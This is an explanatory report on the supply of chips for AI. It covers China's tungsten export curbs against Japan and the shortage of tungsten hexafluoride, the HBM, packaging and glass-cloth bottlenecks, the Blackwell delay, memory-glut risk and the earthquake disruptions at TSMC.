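A chip has its transistors at the bottom and many layers of wiring above them, with insulation in between. To connect the layers, a factory etches narrow holes through the insulation and fills them with metal. Tungsten suits the smallest holes because it withstands heat and its atoms do not drift when current flows through it. It also melts at about 3,400°C, so factories build it up from a gas. TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026) describes the process, called chemical vapour deposition. The factory heats a wafer in a chamber and lets in tungsten hexafluoride and hydrogen, which react on the hot surface:

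$$\mathrm{WF_6 + 3\,H_2 \rightarrow W + 6\,HF}$$

The tungsten stays on the wafer, and pumps remove the hydrogen fluoride. Because tungsten hexafluoride gas reaches the bottom of a hole, tungsten grows on all its walls until the hole is full.

Logic chips use copper for most of their wiring and tungsten for the contacts nearest the transistors. Memory chips need more tungsten, especially 3D NAND, the flash memory that stores data in phones and data centres. 3D NAND stacks memory cells in hundreds of layers, and each layer has its own tungsten word line, the wire that selects a row of cells. A 200-layer design takes about 200 rounds of deposition, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026). As manufacturers added layers, world demand for tungsten hexafluoride, the gas used to deposit the tungsten, grew from about 4,500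 tonnes in 2020 to nearly 9,000 in 2025.

### From tungsten powder to AI processors

Making an AI accelerator requires tungsten hexafluoride for both its logic and the high-bandwidth memory beside it. Samsung and TSMC each use between 900 and 1,000 tonnes a year, SK Hynix about 700 and Micron about 500, according to Huxiu's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026). Together they account for roughly a third of world demand. They buy from gas makers in Japan, South Korea and China, which get their tungsten powder mostly from China.

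*Tungsten Hexafluoride* (Global Semi Research, 2026) estimates that the powder makes up 60% to 70% of the cost of producing the gas, but that the gas makes up less than 1% of the cost of a memory chip. Chipmakers can therefore pay almost any price for the gas, as they can for helium. The gas makers are much more exposed. Japan has no commercial tungsten mine, and its two producers of the gas get more than 90% of their tungsten from China. They cannot easily switch suppliers, because few refiners outside China make large quantities of powder pure enough for chips.

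### The dispute over Taiwan

In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded over the following months with a series of trade measures. On 6 January 2026, its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and to anyone whose purchases would strengthen Japan's military. Tungsten, which is used in armour-piercing shells and missile parts as well as chips, had been on China's export control list since February 2025.

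The January ban does not formally cover powder for making chip gas, but the powder stopped arriving in Japan anyway, and the Japanese newspaper Nikkei described the industry as facing an ambiguous control. A Chinese exporter probably struggles to show that nothing made by a Japanese chemical company's customers will ever reach the military. The vagueness also helps Beijing because officials can slow or speed up licences without announcing a new policy.

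In April, the Korean trade publication The Elec reported that the two Japanese gas makers had warned Samsung and a smaller Korean foundry, DB HiTek, of possible interruptions. Their stocks would last until May or June. *Targeted cut* (Heinlein, 2026) adds that China did not restrict South Korea's own tungsten supplies, and in June quickly rejected an American request to restore exports to Japan.

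### Half or zero

Reports disagree on how far shipments fell. Main, in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*, cites Nikkei's figure that Japan's tungsten imports from China in April were 50% below their 2025 monthly average. Chinese reports put shipments at zero for three months in a row. Both can be true because Nikkei counted all kinds of tungsten, much of which goes into cutting tools, while Huxiu's zero refers only to high-purity powder. Wallstreetcn's *六氟化钨暴涨* (2026) applies the zero to all tungsten products, which Nikkei's figure contradicts.

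The loss of ordinary tungsten also did damage. In late April, the cutting-tool maker Mitsubishi Materials Hardmetal told customers that it would limit their orders (*Notice on Order Restrictions for Our Products Due to Tungsten Supply Shortages*, 2026).

China also sells the finished gas, but these exports did not fill the gap. According to SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026), Japan received about 6 tonnes in January and none in February.

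### Which companies stopped

The two gas makers are Kanto Denka Kogyo, with capacity of about 1,200 tonnes a year, and Central Glass, with about 1,000. Main's article calls the first "Showa Denko Kanto", but Showa Denko was a different chemical company, now part of Resonac. Global Semi Research adds a third company, Mitsui Chemicals, which it says left the market in February. Gas Review's *Mitsui Chemicals withdraws from NF3 business after production halt at Shimonoseki plant* shows that Mitsui left the market for a different chip gas, nitrogen trifluoride.

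The claim that Kanto Denka and Central Glass would close for good seems to have grown stronger as it was repeated. In April, The Elec reported warnings and possible cuts. By June, the Chinese chemical site ChemNet expected a permanent halt from 1 July, and posts on Chinese social media gave a date for the last shipment. *AI memory boom turns WF6 squeeze into an opening for CXMT* (Liang, 2026) more cautiously describes planned adjustments or exits by some suppliers. Heinlein and Global Semi Research both state the closure as fact.

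Kanto Denka denied this at a results briefing on 8 June, saying that it could still buy raw material, had recycled tungsten and supplies from other countries, and would still be able to produce. Its forecasts support the denial. Kanto Denka Kogyo's *2026年3月期 決算説明会* (2026), a set of investor slides dated 25 May, projects that sales of special gases will rise from ¥42.9 billion to ¥65.5 billion in the year to March 2027. Projected sales are higher in the second half, which starts in October, than in the first.

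That forecast covers more than a dozen gases, so growth in the others could hide the loss of one. But the slides list tungsten among the costs that will reduce profit in the second half compared with the first, which makes sense only if the company expects to keep buying it. The evidence on Central Glass is thinner. Wallstreetcn cites Japanese press reports that both companies were still producing.

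It is unclear how Kanto Denka kept buying tungsten when exports of high-purity powder had fallen to zero. It may have bought tungsten in less refined forms, or shipments may have resumed after April. It also has a factory in Xuancheng, China, that makes tungsten hexafluoride and other products and has begun selling to Japan. If those sales include the gas, the company has moved part of its production to the country that controls the metal.

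### After 1 July

Supply remained tight through the summer. DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026), published in late July, reports that Peric, China's largest producer of the gas, had switched to market-based pricing. *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026), published in early September, describes memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China as rapidly adding capacity, which they would be unlikely to do if their existing factories were short of gas. There is no report of a chip factory cutting output for lack of gas.

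The arithmetic in two of the gloomier forecasts is also wrong. TMTPost's *六氟化钨断供，扼住全球芯片"咽喉"* (2026) predicted a shortage of about 2,000 tonnes in the second half of 2026, but the two Japanese companies together make only about 1,100 tonnes in six months. Global Semi Research put the shortage at about a quarter of world demand, but its own figures imply about 11%. Without the Japanese companies, world capacity would fall from 12,000 tonnes to 9,800, against demand of just over 11,000 tonnes in 2026. That is still serious, and the shortage could be worse for the purest grades, in which the Japanese companies specialise. In April, customers were still testing Chinese gas for the most advanced chips.

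The price of the tungsten hexafluoride grade used in most advanced chips, which is 99.9999% pure, rose from 800–1,000 yuan per kilogram in 2025 to 2,200–3,000 yuan ($325–$440) in June 2026. The two main Korean gas makers, SK Specialty and Foosung, announced price increases of 70% to 90%. Even tripling the price adds no more than about 2% to the cost of a memory chip.

### Samsung and SK Hynix

TMTPost has the most detailed account of how the two Korean memory makers coped, but it treats the permanent closure as fact, so its other claims need some caution. It reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had bought about 80% of their gas from Japan, but SK Hynix had already begun to add other suppliers and quickly moved orders to SK Specialty, Foosung and Peric when the warnings came. Samsung had relied more on the Japanese companies and had to rush the approval of new suppliers, which normally takes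 18 to 24 months. Rushing it risks letting through impurities that ruin wafers.

The difference between the two may be smaller than this suggests. SK Specialty reportedly signed a contract for 150 tonnes a month, or 1,800 tonnes a year. That is more than twice what SK Hynix uses, so either other customers share it or the figure is wrong. Peric also can't have been a large supplier to SK Hynix's Korean factories before the crisis. China exported about 64 tonnes of the gas in January and February, of which about 8 tonnes went to countries other than Taiwan, Malaysia and Japan. SK Hynix uses about 117 tonnes in two months, though Peric could supply the company's Chinese factories without exporting anything.

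Reports also conflict on whether Samsung already had Peric as an approved supplier. TrendForce lists Samsung among Peric's customers, while Huxiu lists SK Hynix and leaves Samsung out. If Huxiu is right, SK Hynix did have a head start over Samsung. Either way, neither company reported lost production, so the benefit of SK Hynix's extra suppliers was probably a lower risk of spoiled wafers and less pressure to accept whatever terms it was offered.

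### Why more suppliers did not solve the problem

A fire at Kanto Denka eight months before the warnings shows the value of a second supplier. The fire, on 7 August 2025, killed one worker at the company's Shibukawa plant and damaged one of two lines making nitrogen trifluoride, which chip factories use to clean their equipment. Kanto Denka made 90% of Japan's supply. Claims Journal reported that the flash-memory maker Kioxia expected no immediate effect, because it had stocks and other sources. According to TrendForce's *Japan's Kanto Denka Fire Threatens NF₃ Supply* (2025), Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, appeared to have no other source and was hurrying to find one.

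Kanto Denka's slides show that its sales volumes of tungsten hexafluoride rose in the year to March 2026, while those of nitrogen trifluoride fell because of the fire. Some observers had expected the fire to reduce output of tungsten hexafluoride too, because nitrogen trifluoride is an ingredient, and Global Semi Research says it did.

Buying from both Kanto Denka and a Korean company protected a chip factory well against a fire in Shibukawa, but much less against the loss of Chinese tungsten, because Korean gas makers also depend on Chinese powder. China chose to keep supplying them, so Korean chipmakers faced higher prices rather than shortages. A buyer with one supplier in each of Japan, South Korea and China would still depend on China for most of the tungsten in its gas. Moving orders from Japan to South Korea or China does not reduce that dependence, and moving them to China adds a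 dependence on Chinese gas.

Replacing the Japanese companies would mean building new capacity and getting customers to approve it, which TrendForce estimates would take 18 to 24 months. When the warnings went out, stocks covered two or three months. By these figures, if supply had stopped, the shortage would have lasted more than a year. Production held up because Kanto Denka kept operating and chipmakers could buy from companies they had already approved, not because there was enough stock.

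New sources of the metal will take longer. Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese maker of cutting tools, announced in May that it had stopped buying tungsten from China and would use American and recycled material. Its subsidiary A.L.M.T. is spending about ¥16 billion on a powder plant that will raise its capacity by about half but will not open until the first half of fiscal 2028, according to Seisanzai Japan. Recycled tungsten is also not yet pure or plentiful enough for most chip gas.

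Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some of the word lines in 3D NAND. Samsung has used it since 2024, and SK Hynix plans to use it in a 375-layer design. Huxiu estimates that chipmakers will use only about 30 tonnes of molybdenum for this purpose in 2027, compared with at least 8,000 tonnes of tungsten hexafluoride. Molybdenum also offers little protection from Beijing, which put it on the control list on the same day as tungsten.

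China's controls thus raised costs for companies in South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, whose governments were not the target, and had less effect on the Japanese government. Heinlein reports that by July, further Japanese policy moves had strained relations more and China was still reaffirming the restrictions. Chinese gas makers benefited. Investors responded to a story about Japanese closures that was at least half wrong, and by late June Peric's share price had risen 865% since the start of 2026.

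### The dispute over dichlorosilane

In September, China took a second trade measure against Japan, this time on imports. It covers dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films of silicon and its compounds. Japan is the leading producer of the purest grades. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that since 8 September, importers have had to pay a cash deposit of up to 99.2% to bring the gas into China from Japan. China says that Japanese companies, including Shin-Etsu Chemical, have been selling it too cheaply and harming Chinese producers. The measure is provisional until an investigation ends.

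The deposit is a charge on imports, although some coverage treats it as another export restriction. Chinese chipmakers can still buy Japanese dichlorosilane at up to about twice the price, and they pay the extra unless the Japanese sellers cut their prices. Most will probably keep buying it if they have no equally pure Chinese gas. The deposit may hurt Japan more over several years, because it gives Chinese producers a protected market in which to improve their product. Chinese makers of tungsten hexafluoride followed a similar path, raising their share of the domestic market for the purer grades from under 5% to about 65% by 2025. That is why China could restrict tungsten powder in 2026 without running short of the gas.

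## Shortages of packaging, memory and glass cloth

AI companies have been short of chips since 2023. For most of that time, the cause was demand growing faster than a few steps in the supply chain could expand, rather than a war, flood or export ban. In late 2024 the main bottleneck was advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and during 2025 it became the memory itself. Factories kept running throughout, but AI buyers had to wait for chips, and makers of phones and computers had to pay more for memory, which they buy from the same three firms.

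### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

The best public data on these shortages come from *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. It estimates how much four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used of the world's output of HBM, CoWoS packaging and advanced logic wafers in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Advanced logic wafers here means the 3 nm and 5 nm generations that TSMC uses for AI processors.

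The companies do not publish these figures, so Epoch AI works them out. It starts with each designer's revenue and estimates how many chips of each type the designer sold. It then moves those chips back in time, because packaging starts about eight weeks before a sale, and adds chips that designers built but did not sell. Finally, it converts chips into inputs. For packaging, the number of wafers used is

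$$W = \frac{N}{k\,y}$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $k$ is how many fit on one packaging wafer and $y$ is the fraction that survive the process. A failed package also wastes the processor and memory inside it, so Epoch divides by $y$ for those inputs too.

To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch divides TSMC's revenue from each generation by a typical wafer price, about $20,000 at 3 nm, and scales up the result to account for TSMC's 90% market share. For HBM, it divides one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. By these estimates, capacity grew from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a month at the end of 2025, which gives a total of about 645,000 wafers for 2025. Nvidia's chips used about 377,000 of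 them, or 58%.

The table gives the four designers' combined share of world supply in four of the quarters.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened, partly because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

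The four designers used only about a tenth of the advanced logic wafers in either year. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. AI designers who wanted more logic could therefore outbid phone makers. They could not do this for packaging or HBM, because AI chips already used nearly all of the supply, leaving few other buyers to outbid.

But a high share does not prove a shortage. The HBM share jumped in early 2025 partly because American export controls had just cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled heavily in December 2024. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

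The quarterly figures are also less certain than the annual ones. Epoch warns that its packaging estimate for early 2025 and its HBM estimate for late 2025 are especially sensitive to its assumptions about timing. A separate Epoch estimate, which assumes a longer delay between making logic and selling chips, puts the four designers' share of packaging above 90% for 2025, compared with 87% in the main dataset. Packaging supply may therefore have eased less than the table suggests, though in both estimates logic was much less constrained than packaging or HBM.

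### Which step is tightest now

Epoch's data stop at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027, and the supply of logic chips to tighten as Nvidia's next processors, called Rubin, moved to 3 nm.

Later evidence mostly supports this. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a research note from July 2026, cites a forecast that the gap between packaging supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. It says that HBM allocation had become the binding constraint, and argues that Nvidia's approval of each memory maker's product now matters more than how much memory the makers can produce. The argument about approval is less convincing as an explanation of the shortage, because Nvidia approved all three makers for Rubin in June, so its approval mainly affects how they divide the orders. SK Hynix was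 expected to get 60–70% of them and Samsung 20–30%.

The supply of logic chips did tighten. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes and its CoWoS packaging were in short supply. On its October earnings call, TSMC announced an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan because of customer demand, but volume production there will not start until the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn. TSMC also moved up the opening of its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027.

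Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, needs more wafers and is also short of optical components and circuit boards, according to *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026). In September, its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that his forecast also allowed for doubts about whether customers' data centres would be ready in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

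Memory is probably still the tightest step in December 2026, with 3 nm wafers close behind, but nobody has published figures that settle the ranking. The ranking matters less when several steps are near their limits, because the industry can make only as many AI chips as its scarcest input allows. If there is enough packaging for 120 chips, enough logic for 105 and enough HBM for 100, doubling HBM output yields only five more chips. This is why waiting times fell little when the packaging shortage eased.

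### Why HBM uses so much of a wafer

HBM is a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in nearly every phone and computer. The same factories can make either, but HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to ExcessChip's *Intel Warns Global Memory Chip Shortage Could Last Until 2028*.

Part of the reason is the design. An HBM stack has up to a dozen or more memory chips on top of each other, with thousands of vertical connections running through the silicon. Those connections and the very wide data interface take up space that could otherwise store data. The other part is waste. Manufacturers have to throw away more chips, and one badly bonded layer can ruin the whole stack. If $a$ is the area per gigabyte compared with ordinary DRAM, $q$ the relative share of good chips, $s$ the chance that each layer bonds successfully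 and $n$ the number of layers, then HBM needs

$$R = \frac{a}{q\,s^{n}}$$

times as much wafer area. Suppose HBM takes twice the area, yields 80% as many good chips, and each of 12 layers has a 98.5% chance of bonding. The whole stack then survives 83% of the time, and $R$ is about 3. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how modest losses at each stage add up.

Each extra gigabyte of HBM reduces the world's output of ordinary memory by about three gigabytes. ExcessChip reports that AI servers were expected to use 53% of global DRAM capacity in 2026. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts that competition for memory will intensify as companies build more AI infrastructure.

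### Why three firms make it and new factories take years

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM because most of their rivals failed. Memory chips are largely interchangeable, so prices collapse when there are too many of them. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida. A newcomer to HBM would have to master advanced DRAM, learn to stack it and then pass each customer's tests. CXMT, the most advanced Chinese maker, also has to work around American export controls.

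New factories take at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI. The owner has to construct a building with extremely clean air, order machines that have long waiting lists, and adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps until most of the chips work. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecast that SK Hynix's new plants would not ease the shortage until at least late 2027. Micron's nearly $10 billion factory in Japan will not ship chips until the second half of 2028, according to PC Gamer. Gartner's *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) likewise forecast no real rebalancing of the memory market before 2028.

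PC Gamer cites a TrendForce prediction that memory supply would grow 23% in 2026 and demand 35%. If the two had been equal in 2025, supply would cover 91% of demand in 2026. Although this gap looks small, prices have to rise a long way before enough buyers give up to close it, because a server or a phone cannot work without memory.

### Who gets the chips

Nvidia has benefited more from the shortages than any other AI chip designer. Epoch estimates that its share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that Nvidia secured about 650,000 packaging wafers for 2026, roughly half of TSMC's expected output. Nvidia could do this because it can promise to buy enormous quantities in advance. By November 2026, its commitments to suppliers and customers came to $540 billion, nearly five quarters' worth of sales (Shilov, 2026,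 *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

Other designers compete for the rest. A company with a good chip design but a small order may have to wait, and CSIS expects longer lead times for firms building AI infrastructure. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports that Nvidia and the large cloud companies are turning to Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, for packaging. TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 in 2028.

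Prices have risen too, but the effect on AI buyers depends on the component. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise in the price of packaging. It would add only about 3% to the cost of an AI chip's components, because packaging was 15% of that cost in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A 20% rise in the price of HBM would add almost 13%, because HBM was 63% of the cost, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Nvidia has so far been able to absorb or pass on such costs, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

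Memory makers gained the most. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three firms will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. It also reports that HBM now sells for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM. If that means price per gigabyte, a wafer of HBM brings in only about a third as much revenue as a wafer of conventional DRAM, which gives makers a reason to shift wafers away from AI. Long-term contracts and Nvidia's importance as a customer probably limit how many they will shift.

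Buyers of ordinary devices have had less protection. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reports that graphics card prices have soared as DRAM supply tightened, and CIGI describes hoarding from Shenzhen to California. CSIS reports higher costs and less certain supply in the industries that depend on memory. Phones and PCs use ordinary DRAM, which memory makers have been cutting back to produce HBM, and CIGI expects no quick relief even if they rebuild capacity for consumer electronics. Cheap phones are probably affected most, since memory is a larger part of their cost.

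The shortage may also create a new dependence on China. American companies that cannot get enough ordinary DRAM are considering Chinese chips. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes a choice between short-term needs and longer-term concerns. American export controls slow China's progress in HBM, but the AI boom gives Chinese memory makers customers for their other memory chips.

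### T-glass and substrate film

An AI chip package sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. The core of the substrate contains woven glass cloth, and for large packages the cloth has to be T-glass, which barely expands when heated. Silicon also expands very little, so if the substrate expands more than the chips on top of it, the package bends and its connections can crack.

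The difference in length between two joined layers is

$$\Delta L = \Delta\alpha \; L \; \Delta T$$

where $\Delta\alpha$ is the difference in their rates of expansion, $L$ their length and $\Delta T$ the change in temperature. A mismatch of one part per million per degree across an 80 mm package comes to 16 micrometres when the temperature changes by 200°C. The solder bumps that join the layers are only tens of micrometres high. Larger packages make this worse. Nvidia's Hopper package held one processor chip of 814 mm², and the Blackwell package that followed it holds two of about that size.

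The Japanese company Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market. Its capacity will grow little before mid-2027 at the earliest, according to TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026). The glass melts at 1,600–1,700°C, and manufacturers have to spin it into yarn and weave that into an ultrathin cloth. Companies in Taiwan and China are trying to copy it, but too little of their output is good enough. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* reports price rises of 20–30%. Delivery times for the copper-clad boards that contain the cloth have risen from the usual 8–10 weeks to more than 20.

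Nittobo is tripling capacity at its Fukushima plant and doubling yarn production in Taiwan. A competitor, Nanya Plastics, will also weave about 20% of Nittobo's glass cloth by 2027. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at Yole Group, does not expect supply to catch up with demand before the second half of 2027. He says Nvidia has contacted Nittobo directly to secure its share, which he had never seen a chip designer do with a supplier of this material. Other chip designers may have to compete for the remaining supply.

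Hachemi warns that other substrate materials could run short in the same way, including build-up film, the insulation between the substrate's layers of wiring. Nearly all of it comes from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. The firms that make the finished substrates are also short of capacity, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with two of them, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to expand it.

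T-glass is in some ways a worse chokepoint than tungsten hexafluoride, because Nittobo's customers have no other sizable supplier. But no AI chip producer has reported stopping production for lack of glass cloth.

### The Blackwell delay

A design mistake can have much the same effect as a shortage. Nvidia had planned to ship its new Blackwell processors in large numbers in late 2024. That August, The Information reported that Nvidia had told Microsoft and another large cloud company to expect a delay of three months or more because of a design flaw. Microsoft, Google and Meta had together ordered tens of billions of dollars' worth of the processors.

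Blackwell joins two large processor chips in one package, using a newer version of CoWoS called CoWoS-L. The research firm SemiAnalysis traced the flaw to parts of the package expanding at different rates, which made it warp. Nvidia confirmed only that it had changed a mask, a template for printing a chip's layers, to increase the share of usable chips. In October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Blackwell had worked but too few of the chips were usable, and that the mistake was entirely Nvidia's. Epoch also reports that the mask change had fixed the problem by late 2024.

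The timing was bad because packaging supply was at its tightest. When more packages fail, $y$ falls and each good chip uses more packaging capacity. If half fail, each good chip uses twice the capacity it would with no failures.

Blackwell sales reached about $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, so the flaw itself delayed the chips by about three months. Problems with the complete server racks, including overheating, then held up some customers for longer. The Information reported in January that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their rack orders, and that OpenAI had asked Microsoft for older chips at a Phoenix data centre that was supposed to get Blackwell.

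Customers could keep adding compute by buying older chips, though these were less capable than the hardware they had planned for. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 of its older H200s in the last quarter of 2024, more than half of the AI chips it sold that quarter. Google and Amazon were better protected than Microsoft because they could use more of their own processors. Having several cloud providers would not have helped an AI developer much if all of them were waiting for Blackwell.

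### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Despite these high prices, memory makers are wary of building too fast after the last glut. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, and the makers cut production and took heavy losses. A factory ordered during a shortage opens two or three years later, along with the factories competitors ordered for the same reason, so the new supply can cause another glut.

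Producers also profit from expanding cautiously. The market researcher IDC (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand but adds that producers are deliberately limiting supply and prioritizing profit over volume. It is hard to tell whether they are being prudent or are an oligopoly enjoying high prices, because both would lead to the same construction plans.

Some of that caution has since faded. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026), published in September, expects DRAM capacity to rise 50% between 2026 and 2028, and the new supply to arrive more than six months earlier than it had previously forecast. Samsung is spending $34 billion on HBM. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, argues that the real danger may come when the new factories start up. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028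 as chipmakers expand*, reported that investors came to share that worry in July.

In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a September CSIS analysis, Howell (2026) argues that AI's demand for HBM has created shortages across many industries and also raised the risk of overcapacity later. If a government wants more memory made at home, its new factories might therefore open during a glut.

Whether a glut arrives depends mostly on how fast demand grows. Suppose supply covers 91% of demand in 2026, as TrendForce's growth rates imply, and then grows 50% in two years. Supply would catch up by 2028 if demand grew about 17% a year, but the shortage would worsen if demand kept growing at its 2026 rate of 35%. This is a rough guide, because factories also learn to fit more memory on each wafer, while a shift towards HBM reduces the amount per wafer. But a moderate slowdown in AI spending would be enough to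 turn the shortage into a glut.

Long-term contracts shift some of the risk of overbuilding from memory makers to their customers. TechInsights reports that these contracts are becoming more common among large buyers, and Counterpoint expects no gradual fall in prices for at least a year and a half because of them. Firm orders let a memory maker build with less fear of another downturn like the one in 2023. But if AI spending fell sharply, customers such as Nvidia could owe suppliers for memory they had no use for.

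A memory glut would help AI developers for a while, since memory is the largest part of what an AI chip costs to make, but it could hurt them in the longer term. Earlier gluts drove Qimonda and Elpida out of business. If another one forced out one of the three remaining HBM makers, only two would be left when the next shortage began.

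## Taiwan's chip factories under earthquake and blockade

Taiwan makes most of the processors that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC does most of the packaging that joins the processors to the memory there. Strong earthquakes halted work at TSMC's factories in April 2024 and January 2025, and the company recovered quickly both times. A Chinese blockade would be much harder to recover from, because it would cut off the power, materials and foreign engineers that a factory needs to restart.

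### How much Taiwan still makes

A Bloomberg Economics report, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2024. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* puts Taiwan's share of these chips at more than 90%. The higher figure is probably the better guide for AI, because world capacity includes Samsung's and Intel's factories, which make few of the leading AI processors.

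TSMC has begun to move some production abroad. It announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, and the factory reached high-volume production in late 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). The factory makes 4 nm chips and was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. The Heritage Foundation estimates that it can make up to 24,000 wafers a month, or about 2.3% of the world's advanced output in 2026. That implies a world total of about a million wafers a month, so "advanced" must cover several generations of chips, and Arizona's share of 4 nm chips alone would be higher.

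Many chips made in Arizona have still needed packaging in Taiwan. Muhammad Zuhair, in *TSMC Arizona Chips Are Reportedly Being Flown Back to Taiwan For Packaging*, cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC was flying wafers there because it lacked packaging capacity in the United States. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand that capacity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026), and it also plans its own packaging plants in Arizona. Until there is enough American capacity, most AI processors made in Arizona will probably still go to Taiwan for packaging, and a blockade would hold them up too.

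### The earthquakes of 2024 and 2025

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. TSMC evacuated some buildings and halted work during the shaking and the first aftershocks (Fortune, 2024). Within ten hours, 70% of its machines were running again, and more than 80% at newer factories. All its factories were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). TSMC put the loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance. It scrapped some wafers but did not say how many.

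Some early reports described much worse damage. A source told DIGITIMES that the earthquake had broken beams and columns at TSMC's 3 nm factory in Tainan and stopped all its EUV machines. TSMC later said it had found no structural damage and that its EUV machines were unharmed. The company has an interest in reassuring customers, but a factory with broken columns could hardly have returned to normal in three days.

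The second earthquake, on 21 January 2025, had a magnitude of only 6.4 but cost more. TSMC (2025) estimated a loss of NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million) after insurance, equal to just over half a day of its revenue that month. It again reported no structural damage and did not change its revenue forecast for the year.

Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, but the damage depends on how hard the ground shakes under the factory. The 2025 earthquake struck the south of the island, where TSMC makes its most advanced chips, and aftershocks continued through the Lunar New Year holiday. *Around 20,000 TSMC Wafers Reported Damaged by Earthquake*, published by TechPowerUp, cites unnamed insiders who expected TSMC to scrap between 10,000 and 20,000 wafers. TSMC did not confirm this, but the figure is plausible because the loss works out at $8,000 to $16,000 per wafer, somewhat below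 the $20,000 price of a finished 3 nm wafer.

### Why recovery took days

Taiwan has thousands of earthquakes a year, and TSMC has strengthened its earthquake protection since 1999, when an earthquake killed more than 2,000 people on the island. A building sways most when the ground shakes at the building's own natural frequency. In the simplest model, steady shaking at that frequency grows by a factor of about

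$$A \approx \frac{1}{2\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly the building's swaying dies away. At a damping ratio of 2%, the building moves 25 times as much as the ground. At 10%, it moves five times as much. Real earthquakes are too short and irregular to produce such large effects, but damping still helps. Engineers raise the ratio by installing dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car, and they can put sensitive machines on platforms that isolate them from the floor.

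TSMC's newer factories recovered faster in 2024, which may reflect better construction. But the shaking was strongest at Hsinchu, where TSMC has many older factories, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

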